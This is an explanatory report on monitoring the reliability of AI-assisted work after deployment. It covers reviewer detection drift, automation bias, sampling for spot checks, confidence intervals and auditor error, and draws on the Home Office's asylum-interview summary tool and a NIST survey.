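# Monitoring the reliability of AI-assisted work over time: methods and limits

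## What is monitored, and the four things that can change

An AI-assisted workflow is a repeated task in which an AI system produces an output and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Examples include a radiologist making a diagnosis from a head scan after software highlights suspect regions, and an official receiving a machine-written summary of a long interview. Organisations usually test such a system before they adopt it. Monitoring means continuing to measure, week by week after adoption, whether the results are still correct. The methods range from grading a sample of finished work to inserting known mistakes into the work and counting how many the staff catch.

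### From incoming case to later outcome

Take a team that handles applications, each with an interview transcript of about fifty pages. The AI system drafts a one-page summary of the transcript. A reviewer, the person who checks AI output as part of the workflow, compares the draft with the transcript as far as time allows, then accepts it, corrects it or writes a new one. The summary she passes on is the final result, and a colleague relies on it to decide the application. Months later there may be another kind of outcome, such as an appeal, a complaint or a court ruling that a fact was missing, but many cases never produce one.

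The example resembles a real case at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. In 2024 the ministry piloted a language model that summarises asylum interviews. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with the tool spent 23 minutes less on each transcript than a comparison group, a saving of about a third. The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026.

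A manager of such a team wants to know its epistemic reliability, which is how often the workflow's final results are correct for a stated kind of case and period. An example is "In March, 98% of the summaries of first interviews were correct." The shorter claim "The tool is 98% accurate" doesn't state epistemic reliability, because it leaves out the kind of case, the period and everybody who handled the draft after the tool produced it.

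The Home Office pilot shows how much those people matter. Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and they withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The ministry then checked a sample of decisions, found that about the same share were sound with the tool as without it, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. That conclusion applies to a workflow in which specialists screen the summaries first. In live use, this screening seems to have nearly disappeared. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report from Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, puts the share of summaries that subject matter experts checked between April and July at 0.3%.

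So the decision-makers have become the main check on the summaries, and it is unclear how strong a check they are. Norris (2026), the responsible minister, stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires decision-makers to verify the AI output against the original source. Both statements can be true, because a duty to read the file does not include a duty to compare the summary with it line by line. The pilot's reassuring result would not carry over to the live workflow even if the model had stayed the same.

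A benchmark score is even further from what the manager needs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually with known answers, and the score measures how well a model did on them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain why testing before deployment falls short. Most of it happens in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use, and a model can give different outputs for the same input. They add in a footnote that models are often part of larger systems and workflows, which produce cases that benchmarks do not currently measure. For the summary team, the most obvious problem is that the score does not account for the reviewer. At best, it estimates how often the drafts are wrong on the benchmark's cases rather than the team's own.

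*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output before it does harm, as the reviewer of summaries does. In systemic oversight, someone watches many outputs over days or weeks and changes the AI system, the task or the organisation. Monitoring is systemic, and it has to cover the reviewer too. For that reason, an auditor, who later grades a sample of the finished work to measure its quality, takes no part in the daily work.

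### The escape rate

Three rates describe what happens between the draft and the final summary. The AI error rate, p, is the share of drafts that are wrong before review. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that she marks as wrong. Here, a summary counts as wrong if it misstates or leaves out a fact that could affect the decision.

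An AI error that passes review and enters the final result is an escape. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the wrong drafts, so:

escape rate = p(1 − d)

The share of final results that are wrong equals the escape rate plus any errors the reviewers add, and epistemic reliability is 100% minus that total. Reviewers can add errors by "correcting" a draft that was right, or by replacing a mistake they caught with a different one. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong (p) and the reviewer marks 2% of correct drafts as wrong (f). Of 1,000 drafts, 900 are correct, and she marks 18 of these as wrong. If she introduces errors into a third of the 18, six summaries that were correct as drafts go into the file with errors.

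The example below follows only the AI errors and leaves out those added errors. Its figures are invented and count what happens to 1,000 summaries at each stage.

| | p | d | Wrong drafts | Caught in review | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 (2.0%) |
| A year later | 5% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 (2.5%) |
| p back at 10%, d unchanged | 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 (5.0%) |

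Over the year, the AI system's error rate fell from 10% to 5%, but the share of drafts with errors after review rose from 2.0% to 2.5%, because reviewers now catch 50% of the errors instead of 80%. They would have to catch more than 60% for the final results to improve, since missing 40% of a 5% error rate again leaves 2.0%. The daily figures would give the manager little warning. The team now corrects 25 drafts per thousand instead of 80, and a manager would expect roughly that kind of drop from a better model.

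The last row of the table shows an effect of weaker checking that is hidden while the AI error rate is low. If a software update or an unfamiliar batch of cases brings p back to 10%, the escape rate rises to 5.0%, compared with 2.0% at launch, because each wrong draft now has a 50% chance of passing the check instead of 20%. A weaker check therefore makes the workflow more sensitive to every later change in the AI system.

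There is some evidence that d falls when p falls. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's 2016 account of the research, in which people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The 30-point fall in the table is an assumption, because that comparison does not show how large the fall would be in an office that reviews summaries.

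### Four things that can change

A change in the share of correct results can come from a change in the AI system, the mix of cases, the reviewers' judgement or the standard of correctness.

The AI system changes when the vendor replaces the model, somebody edits the prompt, or an engineer alters how the software splits long transcripts. These changes most obviously affect p, but they can also change d, even if the same reviewers work just as hard. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability to spot them. A new model might make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot because they appear in fluent sentences that are nearly right.

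A shift in the mix of cases can look like a change in the AI system. Suppose that p is 5% for short interviews and 20% for long ones that went through an interpreter. If a third of the cases are long, the overall AI error rate is 10%. If two thirds are long, it is 15%, although the system performs on each kind of case just as it did before. A reliability figure therefore has to be tied to a specific kind of case, because the team's average mostly reflects that month's mix of cases.

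Judgement drift is a gradual change in how carefully, how skilfully or by what standard people judge AI output, and it affects d and f. Automation bias is an older term, from research on automation, for one way that checking fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A person who acts on wrong advice commits an error of commission, and a person who overlooks a problem because the aid gave no warning of it commits an error of omission. For example, a reviewer who lets a wrong date of arrest stand in a draft makes an error of commission, and one who doesn't notice that the draft never mentions the arrest makes an error of omission.

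*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than the task requires, which leads to failures. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, and reports that both occur in experts as well as novices. Neither term by itself implies drift, which is a change in the detection rate over time. A team could be equally complacent in its first week and its fiftieth, and its detection rate would then be poor but steady.

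Asking reviewers about over-reliance reveals little. The Home Office interviewed pilot users about it, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their answers are useful, but a reviewer who has overlooked an omission cannot report it.

The standard of correctness can change even when nothing else does. New guidance may require every summary to mention medical evidence, so a draft that would have passed in March counts as wrong in June. Measured p then jumps at once, though the drafts are no worse. Auditors may also become stricter without any new rule, and the reference labels, the answers that graders treat as correct, may be mistaken.

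Several of these changes often happen together, and one can cause another. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable diagnostic system that is given a kind of case unlike its training data and makes a confident but wrong prediction of low cancer risk, which a busy clinician does not question. The case mix has changed, but the patient is harmed because the clinician, after years of good performance from the system, is no longer in the habit of questioning its predictions.

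The asylum tool shows how hard it is to identify why an error rate has changed. In the pilot, specialists rejected 9% of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed when the ministry checked them in live use. Open Rights Group also finds higher error rates in live use than in the pilot. The tool may have got worse, but the ministry has not published the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed. The cases may well differ too, because the pilot ran in two units that the ministry picked for their availability, while the live tool serves all asylum caseworkers. Technical specialists judged the pilot summaries, and subject matter experts judge the live ones. The marking form is also unpublished, so "failed" in 2026 may not mean the same as "inaccurate or incomplete" did in 2024. Any of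 the four kinds of change could explain the gap between 9% and 22%, or all four could contribute.

### What NIST found about monitoring practice

There is no established method for separating these causes. NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest recent survey of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. For the report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, the first with 33 specialists from federal agencies, another with 26 outside experts and another with 157 members of a NIST consortium. They conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent".

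They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether outputs are transparent and of high quality
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and internal rules
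- large-scale impacts: what it does to people and society more widely

The summary team's reliability spans two of these categories. Its AI error rate belongs to functionality, its detection rate to human factors, and its escape rate is a product calculated from both rates. One workshop participant came close to this idea by asking about "joint human-AI performance" over time, which Rao and colleagues file under human factors.

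Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and produced a wider range of unsolved problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues say this could signal a relatively underexplored area. They are right to be cautious, because counting remarks shows what these participants were thinking about, and a different group might have given other proportions. Still, NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the document, lists insufficient research on feedback loops between people and AI first among the gaps it highlights.

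One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", which they explained as "how users change behavior based on using these systems". In this report's terms, they were asking about d and f over time. Rao and colleagues record the question as a gap in the field's understanding of user behaviour and offer no method for answering it.

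## Spot checks: sampling outputs and estimating the error rate

The most direct way to find out whether a workflow still produces correct results is a spot check, which grades a sample of outputs against reference labels. Spot checks are slow because an auditor has to read a fifty-page transcript before she can say that its one-page summary omits nothing important. A team that completes 2,000 summaries a month might manage 200 checks. How much those checks reveal depends partly on how the team chooses the sample and partly on the sample's size, which limits the precision of the estimated error rate however carefully the auditor grades.

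### Drawing and grading the sample

The team first defines the population, which is the full set of outputs that the estimate will describe, such as every summary of a first interview that reviewers passed on in March. Before anybody grades, the team also writes down what counts as an error and what unit it is counting. If one of a summary's thirty statements is wrong, the error rate for that summary is 100% when counting summaries but about 3% when counting statements.

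The team then chooses whether to sample AI drafts or final results. A sample of unedited drafts estimates p. It must include drafts that reviewers later rejected, because omitting them would make the AI system look better than it is. A sample of final results estimates the escapes plus any errors that reviewers added. Auditors can tell the two apart by grading both versions of the same case, if the software keeps the original draft.

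Next, a random number generator picks cases from the complete list, each with the same chance of selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what a set of checks establishes without assuming anything about how people chose the cases. Suppose an auditor finds 4 errors in 200 of the month's 2,000 summaries. From the checks alone, the number of wrong summaries could be between 4 and 1,804, or 0.2% to 90.2%, since nobody has looked at the other 1,800. Only the random draw justifies a narrower range. For the same reason, the auditor can't replace a case she is unable to grade and leave the replacement unreported. If ten of the 200 transcripts are missing and she finds four errors in the remaining 190 cases, the error rate in her sample lies between 2% and 7%.

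The auditor grades without seeing the reviewer's decision, since knowing that a colleague accepted a summary gives her a reason to read it less critically. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of a tool that finds flaws in software, had its annotators label files without seeing the tool's predictions, to avoid confirmation bias. An auditor of summaries has to see the summary eventually, but she can list the important facts in the transcript first. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), by contrast, the graders could see the AI agent's labels and its reasons. That is faster, but a plausible reason may persuade a grader to accept a wrong label.

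### The error rate and its interval

The estimated error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of outputs checked, so 4 errors in 200 checks give 2%. Another random sample of 200 outputs from the same month would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If we drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

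If each check is an independent yes-or-no result with the same chance of an error, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. The textbook interval approximates that distribution with a bell curve. For an observed rate r in n checks, it is:

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 4 errors in 200 outputs, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.9%. The approximation is poor when samples are small or errors are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results and found that, with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the interval is less reliable for a workflow with few errors. When the true error rate is 2%, about 13% of random samples of 100 contain no errors, and the formula then gives an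 interval from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also settled on the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results in samples of 15 to 100. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the summary team, the interval is 0.8% to 5.0%. It contains all three escape rates in the previous section's example, which ranged from 2.0% at launch to 5.0% at worst.

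The detection rate d is even harder to estimate precisely from a spot check, because only the wrong drafts count towards it. If 20 of the 200 sampled drafts are wrong and the reviewer marked 16 of them as wrong, the estimate of d is 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%.

When a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n independent checks all find no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives a value close to 3/n. So 100 clean checks support an error rate below 3%, and 300 support one below 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Statistical software often shows a somewhat higher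 limit, around 3.7% for 100 clean checks with the Wilson method, because a two-sided interval uses a stricter cut-off at each end.

People easily read too much into a small sample with no errors. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction* (2026) describes a check of labels that a language model had helped to produce from clinical trial documents. Experts confirmed all 24 randomly chosen items, and 35 of the 40 in which the model had least confidence. The study infers from these results that accuracy was comparable to that of two people labelling everything independently. But the 24 clean items are consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, so they are weak evidence for that conclusion. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a check finds no problems, readers should ask how thorough its methods were, since an auditor who only skims the transcripts will also report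 a clean sample.

### How many checks a change requires

Monitoring usually has to compare two periods, which takes far more checks than describing one. To tell an error rate of r₁ from a rate of r₂, the number of checks needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two choices the team makes in advance. The team accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (known as 80% power).

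| Rate in the earlier period | Rate in the later period | Checks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 2.5% | about 13,800 |

If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, it would matter a lot to the applicants, but reliably detecting the change would take about 1,140 checks in each period, more than half of a month's output. With 200 checks in each of two months, the team has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

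The top and bottom rows of the table show the two changes in the earlier example, where the AI system improved while reviewers became less attentive. An ordinary audit could detect the fall in the AI error rate from 10% to 5% with two or three months of checks before and after the change. Detecting the rise in escapes from 2.0% to 2.5% would require checking the team's entire output for about seven months before and seven months after. A team that audited both drafts and final results could therefore establish that the AI system had improved but fail to detect that the results had become worse.

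These formulas need a guess at the error rates before the audit starts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review, and that conventional calculations are sensitive to the pilot data behind the guess. Many projects use Cochran's formula, which sets the sample size from a desired margin of error. *LLM Code Smells* used a margin of 5 percentage points and cautiously assumed a 50% rate, which gave a sample size of 381 files. With the same sample size, a summary team could estimate a 2% escape rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is too coarse to tell 2% from 3%.

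The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of outputs checked, and hardly at all on the share of the work they represent unless that share is large. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which used a language model to label examples of English usage, set a target margin of error of 1 percentage point at an expected accuracy of 96%. That takes nearly 1,500 checks whether there are 50,000 examples or 150,000, so the sample is about 3% of the smaller collection and 1% of the larger. A rule such as "check 5% of everything" therefore gives a small team too few checks and a very large one more than it needs.

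Spot checks usually miss rare errors. If a particular serious mistake occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the chance that a month's 200 random checks include it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Over a year, the chance is about 21%. The team would need about 30,000 checks, or twelve and a half years at its current pace, for a 95% chance of sampling the mistake at least once.

### Checking risky cases more often

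Auditors can check only a limited number of outputs, so they often want to focus on those where errors are likely. Stratified sampling lets them do this without biasing the overall estimate. They divide the outputs into groups, called strata, and sample at random within each. They can sample each group in proportion to its size, which is called proportional allocation, or sample higher-risk groups more heavily, which is called risk-based sampling.

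Suppose 1,800 of the month's summaries come from ordinary interviews and 200 from long ones that went through an interpreter. The auditor checks 100 of each and finds 1 error among the ordinary summaries and 12 among the long ones. The raw figure, 13 errors in 200 checks, is 6.5%, and it is wrong as an estimate for the month because half the checks went to a tenth of the cases. To correct it, she multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of the population:

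0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%

The same estimate can be calculated case by case. An ordinary summary had a 1-in-18 chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for 18. A long one had a 1-in-2 chance, so each stands for 2. The sample contained 1 wrong ordinary summary and 12 wrong long ones, so the estimated number of wrong summaries is 1 × 18 + 12 × 2 = 42 out of 2,000, again 2.1%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It works only if the auditor knows every case's chance of selection and no chance is zero. If she never checks summaries of ordinary interviews, weighting can't account for the errors in them.

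An AI system's own confidence can define the groups even if it is unreliable, because it serves only to sort the answers. Choi and colleagues tested this by replaying audits of multiple-choice answers for which they knew the truth. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model with a true accuracy of 80.54%, splitting 200 checks equally among the confidence groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not stratifying, because too many checks went to confidence levels that the model rarely reported.

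In theory, Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate. It assigns checks to each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. With the error rates above, about 147 of the 200 checks would go to ordinary interviews and 53 to long ones. Choi and colleagues found that this allocation reduced the typical error only slightly further, to 2.41 points, and a real team would have to guess the error rates needed to calculate it.

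Some studies avoid weighting by keeping a random sample alongside the targeted one. In the agent skills study, graders checked 293 random records and all 35 records with a low-confidence label, but calculated the overall accuracy from the random records alone. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports separately on 100 random survey responses for a similar reason. A language model had put only 10.3% of the responses in the category of interest, so the researchers added extra examples of that category to their sample. Choosing cases by the model's own label can inflate its apparent agreement with people.

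An October 2026 experiment shows how much an estimate can change when only the sample changes. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in chatbot answers about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. Precision was the share of the scorer's flags that a reference rater agreed with. For answers to a neutral prompt, which asked the chatbot to reconsider, precision was .667 in an audit of 81 responses that deliberately favoured hard cases and .958 (23 of 24 flags) in a representative audit. The reference rater was itself a language model, so neither figure measures how precise a human grader would be. The intervals around the two figures are also wide and overlap slightly. Still, a team that switched from random checks to difficult cases could see a drop of this size and mistake it for a decline in the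 system.

### Looking at the results before the audit is over

Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true error rate 95% of the time only if the team fixes the sample size beforehand and looks at the results once. In practice, auditors check the running total every week, and they may stop when it looks good or continue when it looks bad. Each additional look raises the probability that at least one interval misses the true rate, which reaches about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks.

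A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true error rate. The auditor can therefore look at the results whenever she likes and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

One way to construct the interval is to imagine a bet against each possible error rate, such as 2%. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each check, stakes some of her money on the true rate being higher than 2%. She gains money on each error and loses a little on each correct output, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 2%. If it is, the chance that her money ever reaches £40 is at most 1 in 40, by Ville's inequality. A second gambler bets in the same way that the rate is lower. If either gambler reaches £40, the auditor discards 2%. The auditor repeats this for every other possible rate, and the values that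 remain form the interval. The chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%, however often the auditor looks at the results.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines this technique with a "task-aware" rule, which chooses what to check next based on both how uncertain a label is and how much correcting it would change the final score. The main test used 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, of the kind that determine conservation payments to landowners. Labelling cattle as lions, for example, adds a rare species and could raise a payment, whereas confusing two common, related species may change little. Expert corrections lowered the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94.

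The researchers already had the corrected labels, so they could replay each audit 100 times. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, the task-aware method needed a median of 603 expert checks. Random selection with the same kind of confidence sequence needed 814, and an earlier confidence sequence needed 4,021. Most of the saving came from the newer confidence sequence. Selecting records with the task-aware method instead of at random then cut the remaining checks by about a quarter. The task-aware method predicts each group's error rate from the checks so far and uses every new check to correct the prediction. This worked well on the Kenyan data, where errors clustered strongly by camera station.

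Targeted selection had a much smaller advantage on a collection of news text, where it needed 281 checks instead of 293. The advantage was larger for scores that weight some mistakes more than others. Across five such scores, task-aware selection needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than random selection.

Lin and colleagues also tried a method that needed fewer checks but relies on a statistical model and offers no guarantee when results are examined repeatedly. It estimated the diversity score after a median of 250 checks, and the final interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 replays. But every interval, interim and final, contained it in only 71 replays, although each was nominally a 95.5% interval. An auditor could not have relied on this method to act on interim results.

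Neither Lin and colleagues' method nor the similar one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for change over time. Lin and colleagues audit a fixed set of records and treat the experts as correct. Gao and colleagues use AI grades to direct the human checks and assume that cases keep arriving from the same distribution. A team can get a fixed set by waiting until March is over and auditing March's summaries as a closed batch. If it runs one sequence from January to December while the error rate changes, the guarantee no longer applies to the rate in any particular month.

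### How spot checks go wrong

The most common fault in spot checks is using a convenience sample of whatever was easy to reach, such as recent files, the auditor's own office or cases someone had already queried. Arawjo describes hand-labelled samples collected this way as common practice. Interval formulas assume a random draw, and their results don't show whether the draw was random. In the Home Office's live checks, the Wilson interval around the 22% failure rate runs from 17% to 28%. If the 203 summaries were drawn at random, chance alone would not explain the gap between this result and the pilot's 9%. But if specialists picked summaries that looked doubtful, the interval is not a valid estimate of the failure rate among the rest.

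When errors cluster, an audit gives less information than the same number of independent checks would. Suppose the auditor saves time by taking 10 summaries from each of 20 interviewers, and summaries from the same interviewer tend to be right or wrong together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each interviewer's work, the variance of her estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so her 200 checks give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The simple interval, which assumes independent checks, is then too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, even intervals with the standard correction for clusters contained the true value less often than stated. Drawing individual summaries at random from the whole month avoids this problem but means handling more separate files.

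A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a subgroup. If 5% of interviews went through one interpreting service and a fifth of those summaries are wrong, while only 1% of the others are, the overall error rate is just under 2%. A random sample of 200 would include about ten summaries from that service, and there is roughly an 11% chance that all ten would be correct. Crayton's scorer had a pooled F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsupported claims found, of .916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another, but a statistical test did not establish that the underlying rates differed. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 relevant responses for each. A team worried about a subgroup therefore has to sample it separately.

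Finally, people may know which cases will be checked. Suppose that 10% of drafts are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in files marked for audit but only 50% in the rest. The audit will show an escape rate of 2.0%. If a tenth of the files are marked, the true rate across all files is 4.7%, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise. The remedy is to draw the sample after the reviewers have finished, by a method they cannot predict. A rule such as "every tenth file" fails because staff soon learn which files will be checked.

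## When the standard of correctness is wrong, late or moving

Every interval in the previous section assumes that the auditor grades correctly, but she may overlook half of the wrong summaries. Her reference labels may also arrive months after the work, or cover only cases that somebody already doubted. People's idea of a good summary can also change over a year, even if nobody edits the marking form.

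### Where reference labels come from

A team can take its reference labels from source documents, expert panels, later outcomes or the reviewers' own corrections. For an interview summary, the transcript is the natural standard because it is available at once and doesn't change. But a person still has to notice what the summary leaves out, and the transcript itself can be wrong. If the interpreter mistranslated a date in the interview, a summary that repeats the wrong date will still match the transcript.

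Teams ask experts to judge some questions, such as whether an omitted fact could have affected the decision, and experts disagree. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people graded AI answers over three rounds and still disagreed in the last one, after the researchers had simplified the task. They also tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant.

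Later outcomes, such as appeals, have the advantage of coming from outside the team, but they test the decision rather than the summary. A tribunal may overturn a refusal that rested on a perfect summary, or uphold one even though the summary left out an important fact.

The reviewers' corrections are the easiest labels to get, since the software already stores them. This standard counts a draft as wrong if the reviewer changed it and right if she accepted it, so it never counts the errors she missed. In the first section's example, reviewers caught 80 wrong drafts per thousand at launch and 25 a year later. If we ignore any correct drafts that they changed by mistake, labels from their corrections would show the AI error rate falling from 8% to 2.5%. The true rate fell from 10% to 5%, and the number of wrong drafts that reviewers missed rose from 20 to 25 per thousand.

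### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Rao and colleagues list missing reference data among the barriers to monitoring, and cite research that describes labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or unavailable. Delay also makes recent months look better than earlier ones. Suppose that 40 of each month's 2,000 summaries are wrong, and that appeals expose 20 of these errors, spread evenly over the ten months after the decision. At the end of December, the team knows of 20 errors from January but only 6 from September. A chart of known errors by month of decision therefore slopes down towards the present, although the error rate has not changed.

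The team can remove the slope by giving each month's decisions the same amount of time for errors to surface, for instance by counting only errors that surfaced within six months of each decision. The comparison is then fair but always six months out of date, and the vendor may have replaced the model in the meantime.

Other labels never arrive, and the missing ones are rarely a random sample. Verification bias arises when an earlier judgement determines which cases people check against the truth. Choi and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on this problem in diagnostic tests. If doctors take a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, the cancers that the scan missed are not counted. Appeals have a similar bias. People whose claims succeed have little reason to appeal, so a summary that wrongly helped an applicant rarely produces a label.

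The launch figures from the first section show how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 were wrong. The reviewers marked 80 of these as wrong, along with 18 correct drafts, and accepted the other 902. If auditors verify only the 98 marked drafts, they find only errors that the reviewers caught, so the reviewers' detection rate appears to be 100%. Suppose the auditors also check a random tenth of the accepted drafts and find 2 errors in 90. Without weighting, the reviewers appear to have caught 80 of 82 errors, or 98%. With the weighting from the previous section, the 2 errors count as about 20, and the detection rate is 80%. That estimate depends heavily on two errors, and allowing for chance, the rate could be from about 53% to 94%.

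Acting on the AI's advice can also change the outcome that would have tested it. For example, a hospital system might warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. If 40 of every 100 patients it flags would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases, the records will show only 20 deteriorations per 100 warnings. The warnings will then look wrong 80% of the time instead of 60%, and they will look even less accurate if the treatment improves.

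Advice can also affect the records later used to check it. If a summary leaves out an applicant's injuries, the official may never ask for the medical report that would contradict it. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift, but they record no answer. Withholding the advice in a random share of cases would give outcomes that the advice had not influenced, but in a hospital that means not warning staff about some patients who need help. Where possible, it is better to grade the advice against the evidence available when the system gave it.

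### A flat chart with twice as many errors

Even with prompt labels from a random sample, the measured error rate depends on the auditor's own mistakes. Here p is still the AI error rate, but d and f are now the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates:

measured error rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

In the example below, the AI error rate doubles, the auditor's detection rate halves and her false-alarm rate stays at 2%. The counts are per 1,000 drafts.

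| | p | Auditor's d | Wrong drafts marked wrong | Correct drafts marked wrong | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 60% | 30 | 19 | 4.9% |
| A year later | 10% | 30% | 30 | 18 | 4.8% |

The AI system makes twice as many errors as before, but the chart shows a slight improvement because the auditor now misses 70 wrong drafts per thousand, up from 20. Grading more drafts would narrow the interval around the measured error rate of 4.8%, which is less than half the true rate.

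The first figure, 4.9%, was almost right, but only because the auditor's 20 misses and 19 false alarms nearly cancelled out. A manager who compared that figure with a very careful second audit that year would have concluded that the auditor was reliable.

Her detection rate can halve even if she checks just as carefully. Suppose the original 50 errors were mostly wrong names and dates, and she caught 30 of them. A software update then adds 50 errors of a kind she has never looked for. She still catches 30, but now out of 100. Fatigue or growing trust in the system could produce the same figures, so the chart can't show why the rate fell.

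### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

If the team knows d and f, it can work back to p. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Writing m for the measured error rate, the correction is:

p = (m − f) / (d − f)

For the first row of the table, this gives 2.9/58, or 5%. For the second it gives 2.8/28, or 10%, so the correction recovers the doubling, but only if the team has noticed that d is now 30%. If the team still uses last year's 60%, the second calculation gives 2.8/58, or 4.8%, and the corrected chart is as flat as the uncorrected one.

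The false-alarm rate needs the same care. If f is really 3% in the first year and the team enters 2%, the estimate of p comes out at 6.6% instead of 5%. A small mistake in f has a large effect because far more drafts are correct than wrong. The formula can also give a negative error rate. This happens if the team enters 2% for f and the auditor marks only 3 of 200 drafts as wrong, which makes m 1.5%. The low count may be chance, or a sign that f has fallen.

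The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because it divides the sampling error by d − f. With 200 checks, the measured 4.9% has a margin of about 3 percentage points. After correction the margin is about 5 points if d is 60%, and with the second year's figures it is more than 10. Choi and colleagues, who apply the correction to human graders as well as to AI judges, add the uncertainty about the graders themselves. If the team estimates d from a drafts that it knows are wrong and f from b drafts that it knows are correct, the variance of the corrected estimate from n checks is roughly:

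[m(1 − m)/n + p²d(1 − d)/a + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/b] / (d − f)²

With 50 known wrong drafts and 100 known correct ones, the first year's margin grows to about 7 points. Even an unlimited number of checks would leave a margin of about 4.6 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about f.

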